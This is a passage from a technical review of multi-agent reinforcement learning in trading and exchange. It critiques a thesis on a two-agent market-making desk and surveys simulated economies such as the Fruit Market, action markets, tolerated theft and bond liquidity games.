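The bare split's held-out result worsened from −47.3 to −71.5 ticks during the last three quarters of training, while its training objective continued to improve. The blended desk's result fell in the same way, from −24.3 to −40.3. Lejmi attributes this to the split reward encouraging too much trading. Over this period, the bare split's trading volume was 27% higher than shortly before, and its average position was 21% larger.

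The reward may be only part of the explanation, because the agents may also have overfitted to the four training days. Under the bare split, the two agents' main rewards add up to the desk's profit, so if the quoter's reward rose at its partner's expense, the desk should have done worse on the training days too. If the combined reward rose and only the held-out result fell, the agents had probably overfitted. The charge for later price moves could have helped with either problem, because it discouraged trades that depended on a brief price advantage.

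A rising training score was poor evidence of progress, because the agents could have been getting closer to best responses on the training data while becoming worse at trading on new data.

### Whether learning was stable

Lejmi trained the two agents with independent PPO, which has performed well on cooperative benchmarks. Lejmi acknowledges in the thesis that simultaneous learning has no convergence guarantee here, but relies partly on Mohl and colleagues' report that their agents converged. By convergence, they meant that the training curves were flat, and their market maker hardly traded.

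Lejmi concludes that independent learning did not destabilise the desk when the rewards were well designed. The standard deviation of the last ten evaluations fell from 17.6 ticks with the bare split to 3.5 with the charge and 1.7 with all repairs. Some of this decline would occur in any desk that traded less and held smaller positions. The policies could also have kept changing in ways that had little effect on profit. The repaired desks did avoid large swings late in training, but Lejmi ran each only once.

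A single training run is weak evidence about a learning method. In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026) trained the same execution agent 100 times on replayed Bitcoin data. In 11 of those runs, the trained agent did not trade before the deadline in any of its 500 test episodes. If one of Lejmi's designs failed equally often, there would be an 89% chance of not seeing the problem in a single run.

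Ardaiz and colleagues also found that fixes can interact. In one set of runs, reducing exploration over time cut this failure from 12 runs in 100 to none. When they combined it with a different reward, the failure occurred in 19 of 30 runs. Lejmi's combined desk changes several things at once, so its good result does not show that each change helped or that the combination is reliable.

The comparison between one agent and two has a similar problem, because the redesigned single maker had a limit on losses that the bare split lacked. The fall from −9.6 to −72.3 is therefore not purely an effect of splitting the job. Lejmi also did not report results for a single maker with the charge for later price moves. Such a maker might have performed as well as the repaired desk, which would make the second agent unnecessary.

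The simulator charges no fees, although the exchange does. The combined desk traded about 5.5 units per episode, so a fee of one tick per unit would more than double its loss of 4.3. The exchange also offers market makers rebates, which would reduce the cost. Because the remaining losses are so small, either fees or rebates could matter more than the difference between the two best desks.

### A central learner with 378 actions

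Lejmi rejected a central learner that would choose both agents' actions, arguing that the number of joint actions would make it computationally intractable. But 378 joint actions are not many for a neural network. The agents' networks have layers with 256 units, so an output layer for all 378 would need about 97,000 weights, while the recurrent layer already has almost 400,000.

The amount of data doesn't rule it out either. Training lasted 3.2 million steps, enough to try each combination more than 8,000 times if the learner chose them evenly. In practice the learner would try some far less often, and each would have to work in many market conditions. But a controller could choose the quote first and then the closing action, which would take only 18 + 21 = 39 outputs. Its second choice could depend on the first, so the two actions would still be coordinated.

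A central learner would receive the desk's whole profit, so there would be no need to divide it between two agents. It would also remove the non-stationarity caused by the partner's learning, though the execution agent in the same book would still be changing. It might not learn to trade profitably, and might well learn that not trading loses less. Still, the comparison would have been feasible and a better test of whether the desk needed two learners.

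Lejmi hopes to extend the design to more markets, where the argument becomes stronger. A central learner for two desks would have 378² = 142,884 joint actions, and one for three desks would have about 54 million. Even then, a firm could use one controller for each desk and limit independent learning to the connections between desks.

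## Simulated economies in which agents learn to exchange

An order book matches buyers with sellers automatically, so a trading program only has to decide what to order. In some simulated economies, agents start without knowing that they can trade. Cooperation in these economies means completing a trade that benefits both sides, which the agents have to learn to do together.

### Two agents that could swap

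Suppose one agent holds an apple and another holds a banana. Each gets a reward of 1 from eating its own fruit and 8 from eating the other's. At each step, an agent can eat its fruit or offer to swap it. If both offer, the simulator swaps the fruit. If only one offers, that agent gets nothing.

| | Partner eats | Partner offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent eats** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Agent offers** | 0, 1 | 8, 8 |

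Offering is better than eating only if the partner offers more than one time in eight. Agents discover eating first because it doesn't need a partner. If each agent then explores 10% of the time by picking one of the two actions at random, it offers in 5% of steps, and both offer at the same time only once in 400 steps. An offer therefore earns just 0.4 on average, so both agents learn to keep eating. As in the climbing game, agents miss the best joint action because their individual parts in it have low average rewards.

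Without an automatic swap, each agent has to hand over its fruit without a guarantee of getting any in return. An agent that keeps its own fruit and also receives its partner's gets 9. One that hands over its fruit gets 8 if the partner reciprocates and 0 if not. Keeping the fruit is better whether or not the partner hands over its own, so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. An enforced swap removes the incentive to cheat, but the agents still have to learn that swapping is worthwhile.

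### The Fruit Market

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind used the same fruit rewards in a larger economy, the Fruit Market, in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Apple Farmers pick ripe apples immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of picking a banana. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for a banana. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. Agents lose 0.25 for each tile they move, and an agent that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 per step.

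Each population had 16 agents, ten of which took part in each 1,000-step episode. Every agent had its own network and reward, and trained for an average of 800 million steps.

An agent can make one of 18 offers, such as "3 apples for 2 bananas", which other agents within four tiles can see. When two nearby agents make compatible offers, the simulator swaps their fruit, giving preference to generous offers. An agent can therefore trade more often by offering more, without waiting for its partners to change their offers.

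When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents settled on swapping three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common as banana trees, they settled on three apples for two bananas. Both sides would have gained at any exchange rate the offers allowed, so the rules did not force the agents to respond to supply in this way.

Demand had less effect. Raising the Banana Farmers' reward for an apple from 8 to 40 changed neither the price nor apple production. Johanson and colleagues had expected Banana Farmers to outbid one another. If a Banana Farmer could have gained by outbidding the others, the settled price was not an equilibrium. The researchers trained a new population for each condition, so the results show how prices differ between economies, rather than how trained agents respond when supply changes.

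Some agents learned to be merchants once others were trading. On one map with regional prices, a Banana Farmer bought apples for about 0.38 bananas each and resold some for 1.5. The two Banana Farmers in its region that resold apples earned 1,289 and 1,185 per episode, while the two that did not earned 941 and 927. A merchant can learn to resell on its own because its customers already know how to trade.

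### Where trade did not develop

Trade depended heavily on the design of the simulator and the learning algorithm.

| Change to the Fruit Market | Result |
|---|---|
| No hunger penalty | Almost no trade |
| No hunger penalty, and farmers can pick only the fruit they are good at picking | Trade, but later |
| Actions for dropping or giving fruit instead of offers | No trade |
| An older learning algorithm, A2C | No trade |
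| Swaps only when two offers match exactly | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 runs |
| Offers built up one fruit at a time | Little or no trade in 10 of 14 runs |
| Movement cost of 1 per tile | Very little trade |
| Movement cost of 1, with a permanent marketplace | Regular trade |

The hunger penalty mattered even though trained agents rarely incurred it. It gave them a reason to carry spare fruit, and an agent with no fruit cannot make an offer. Without the penalty, agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average. They also spent their time slowly picking the fruit they preferred, which left them with little that a partner wanted. When agents were prevented from doing this, trade developed without the penalty, but more slowly than with it, so both problems seem to have hindered trade.

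The marketplace gives the clearest evidence that joint exploration was an obstacle. It stayed in one place and was always available to trade at the same price, so agents could learn to trade without a partner that was also learning. It also had unlimited stock, which may explain part of the improvement.

Adding an action that directly accepted the best nearby offer increased trade but changed who benefited. In all 14 runs, one kind of farmer made all the offers and the other only accepted them, and prices favoured those making the offers. When apple and banana trees were equally common, Banana Farmers' earnings rose from about 1,000 to almost 1,500 per episode, while Apple Farmers still earned just over 1,000. Johanson and colleagues suggest that accepting is easier to learn, so the agents that accept settle early and the others adjust their prices to take advantage. The slow learner in the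 game of Chicken had a similar advantage.

### Payments for actions

Agents can also trade actions instead of goods. In *Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2018) let an agent offer part of its reward for a particular action by its partner. If the partner takes that action in the same step, the simulator transfers the payment. They tested this in a repeated game with the following rewards, agent 1's first:

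| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without payments, both agents learned to choose action 1, for a total reward of 1. If agent 1 pays agent 2 a reward of 1 to choose action 2, agent 1 earns 3 and agent 2 earns 1. Over 100 runs, agents that could make payments did worse than those that could not for about the first 1,000 steps, but their total reward then rose steadily.

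The improved outcome is not an equilibrium of a single round. The agents choose simultaneously, so agent 1 would earn 4 instead of 3 by withholding its offer if agent 2 still chose action 2. Agent 2 would then earn nothing and have a reason to switch back. The simulator enforces payment once an agent makes an offer, but it does not require agents to make offers.

The Coin Game appears to create the same incentive. An agent gets 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin belongs to the other agent, the owner loses 2. The owner can pay the other agent 1.25 to step back. If the owner then collects the coin, it ends up with −0.25 rather than −2, while the other agent gets 1.25 rather than 1.

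In 80 runs with two agents, both agents' rewards rose only when they could trade. But the number of trades peaked early and then declined. Schmid and colleagues suggest that agents may have stopped paying because their partner might step back anyway. The researchers fixed the price, so the agents learned when to trade but not what to charge.

### Exchange without enforcement

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) trained four agents to exchange food with no built-in trading mechanism. Each agent gets a reward of 1 per step for eating two kinds of food together and 0.1 for eating only one. An agent can pick up food or drop half a unit. The two foods grow on opposite sides of the map, and a heavy penalty for being in the dark keeps the agents around a campfire at night, where they have little else to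 do.

By about 10,000 training iterations, the agents had learned to forage by day and return to the fire at night. Their behaviour then changed little for another 45,000 iterations before they began to exchange food. Anyone who had stopped training during that period could have concluded that the agents could not learn to trade.

The agents stood at least one cell apart, dropped half a unit of food each and then swapped places. This gave an agent time to take its food back if its partner dropped nothing. When the researchers took control of one agent and made it cheat, its partner always recovered its food.

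Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent gains about 4.5 from a successful exchange and loses 0.5 when cheated, so making an offer is worthwhile if the partner reciprocates more than 10% of the time. Trading small amounts repeatedly limits the loss from each attempt and lets agents withhold further food from a partner that cheats.

The pairs were less able to protect themselves from outsiders, and agents controlled by the researchers stole food from seven of the eight pairs. In a separate trial, one agent learned to leave food for a third agent before trading with its partner. When the researchers stopped it from leaving food, the third agent interfered with the trade. The arrangement resembles what anthropologists call tolerated theft, in which an owner loses less by giving up some food than by defending it.

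The exchange also depended on the agents spending long periods together. With a darkness penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out to gather both foods themselves, traded less and earned less overall. With no penalty, some agents gave away surplus food, but others rarely gave anything in return. Even agents that traded regularly with one partner often traded little or nothing with another.

Prices responded differently from those in the Fruit Market. When patches of one food held six units and patches of the other held four, the agents still exchanged them at close to one for one.

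### Trade with a common reward

A common reward removes the incentive to cheat, but agents may still fail to trade well. In one version of *Multi-Agent Craftax*, a miner, a forager and a warrior share all rewards and depend on each other for supplies. An agent requests an item, and another agent has ten steps to give it.

After a billion training steps, agents trained with MAPPO traded the most, followed by those trained with independent PPO and then those trained with a Q-learning method with summed values. But MAPPO also had the lowest final return, so the number of trades was a poor measure of how well the agents cooperated. The three methods' returns were close, however, and each method had only three runs. Most trained agents died of thirst or hunger because the benefits of sharing food and water came many steps later. An extra reward for holding food and water improved MAPPO's results.

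### Difference rewards in a bond market

In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games*, Vidler and Kaminka (2026) tested whether independent traders could increase the total number of bonds traded. They simulated 1,300 traders and paired them at random in each episode. About two thirds were small traders with up to 10 bonds to trade, and the rest had up to 40. Each trader saw only its own balance and offered between one and all of its bonds.

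Under partial fills, a pair trades the smaller of its two offers. Under exact matching, it trades only if the two offers are equal. In both cases, a trader's payoff is the number of bonds it trades.

Here a trader's offer affects only its own pair, so its difference reward, which is its contribution to total volume, equals the quantity it trades. The trader can observe this quantity without information about the rest of the market.

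Vidler and Kaminka compared this with two other rewards. The global reward was the total volume of all 650 pairs. One trader can change that total by at most 40. If the volume per pair has a standard deviation of 8, the other pairs add noise of about 200. The local reward was

2q − a − p

where q is the quantity traded, a the trader's offer and p a small penalty for meeting the same partner twice in a row. If a trader offers 20 and its partner offers 8, the difference reward is 8 but the local reward is −4. The local reward therefore discourages large offers, even though a large offer never reduces volume under partial fills.

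Over 10,000 episodes with partial fills, traders with difference rewards recorded the highest volume, ahead of those that learned from local or global rewards, those that made random offers, and "greedy" traders that always offered their whole balance.

The learning agents' win over greedy traders is misleading. When offers can be partially filled, no policy can produce more volume than offering everything. The greedy traders recorded less volume because Vidler and Kaminka deducted 20% of the traders' excess offers from it. If balances are spread evenly within each size group, a greedy pair would trade about 5.5 bonds on average, and the deduction would remove about 2. The experiment shows that difference rewards worked better than the other two rewards, but not that learning produced more actual trade than a simple rule.

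With exact matching, about 70% of pairs traded, and difference and local rewards gave almost identical results. Traders could reach a similar rate while exchanging few bonds. If every trader learned to offer a single bond and explored 20% of the time, about 72% of pairs would match. Any two equal offers are an equilibrium, so traders could settle on very small trades even when both had many more bonds to sell.

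Vidler and Kaminka conclude that traders pursuing their own interests also serve the market-wide goal of higher volume. This is true in their model because they define each trader's interest as the quantity it trades. The model has no prices or trading costs, and balances reset after every episode. A real trader that bought 40 bonds and lost $2 on each would add 40 bonds to market volume but lose $80. The model therefore cannot support the abstract's suggestion that traders would be profitable.

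Traders in the model also don't have to discover exchange. They must offer at least one bond, so with partial fills every pair trades from the first episode.

### Language-model traders in 2026

Several exchange experiments from later in 2026 use language models, whose training text already includes descriptions of trade. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents are told in the prompt that they can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. These agents do not have to discover exchange by trial and error, but they still have an incentive to cheat.

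Repeated dealings may help agents learn to exchange. Agents buying and selling labour in *Diagon* (2026) formed reciprocal trading pairs far more often than expected by chance. Buyers with better payment records also tended to end up richer. *Diagon* attributes this to reputation, though wealthier buyers may simply have found it easier to pay.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) did not give its agents a market or instructions to trade. When they had no means of production, they communicated and managed public resources but made no substantive transfers to one another.
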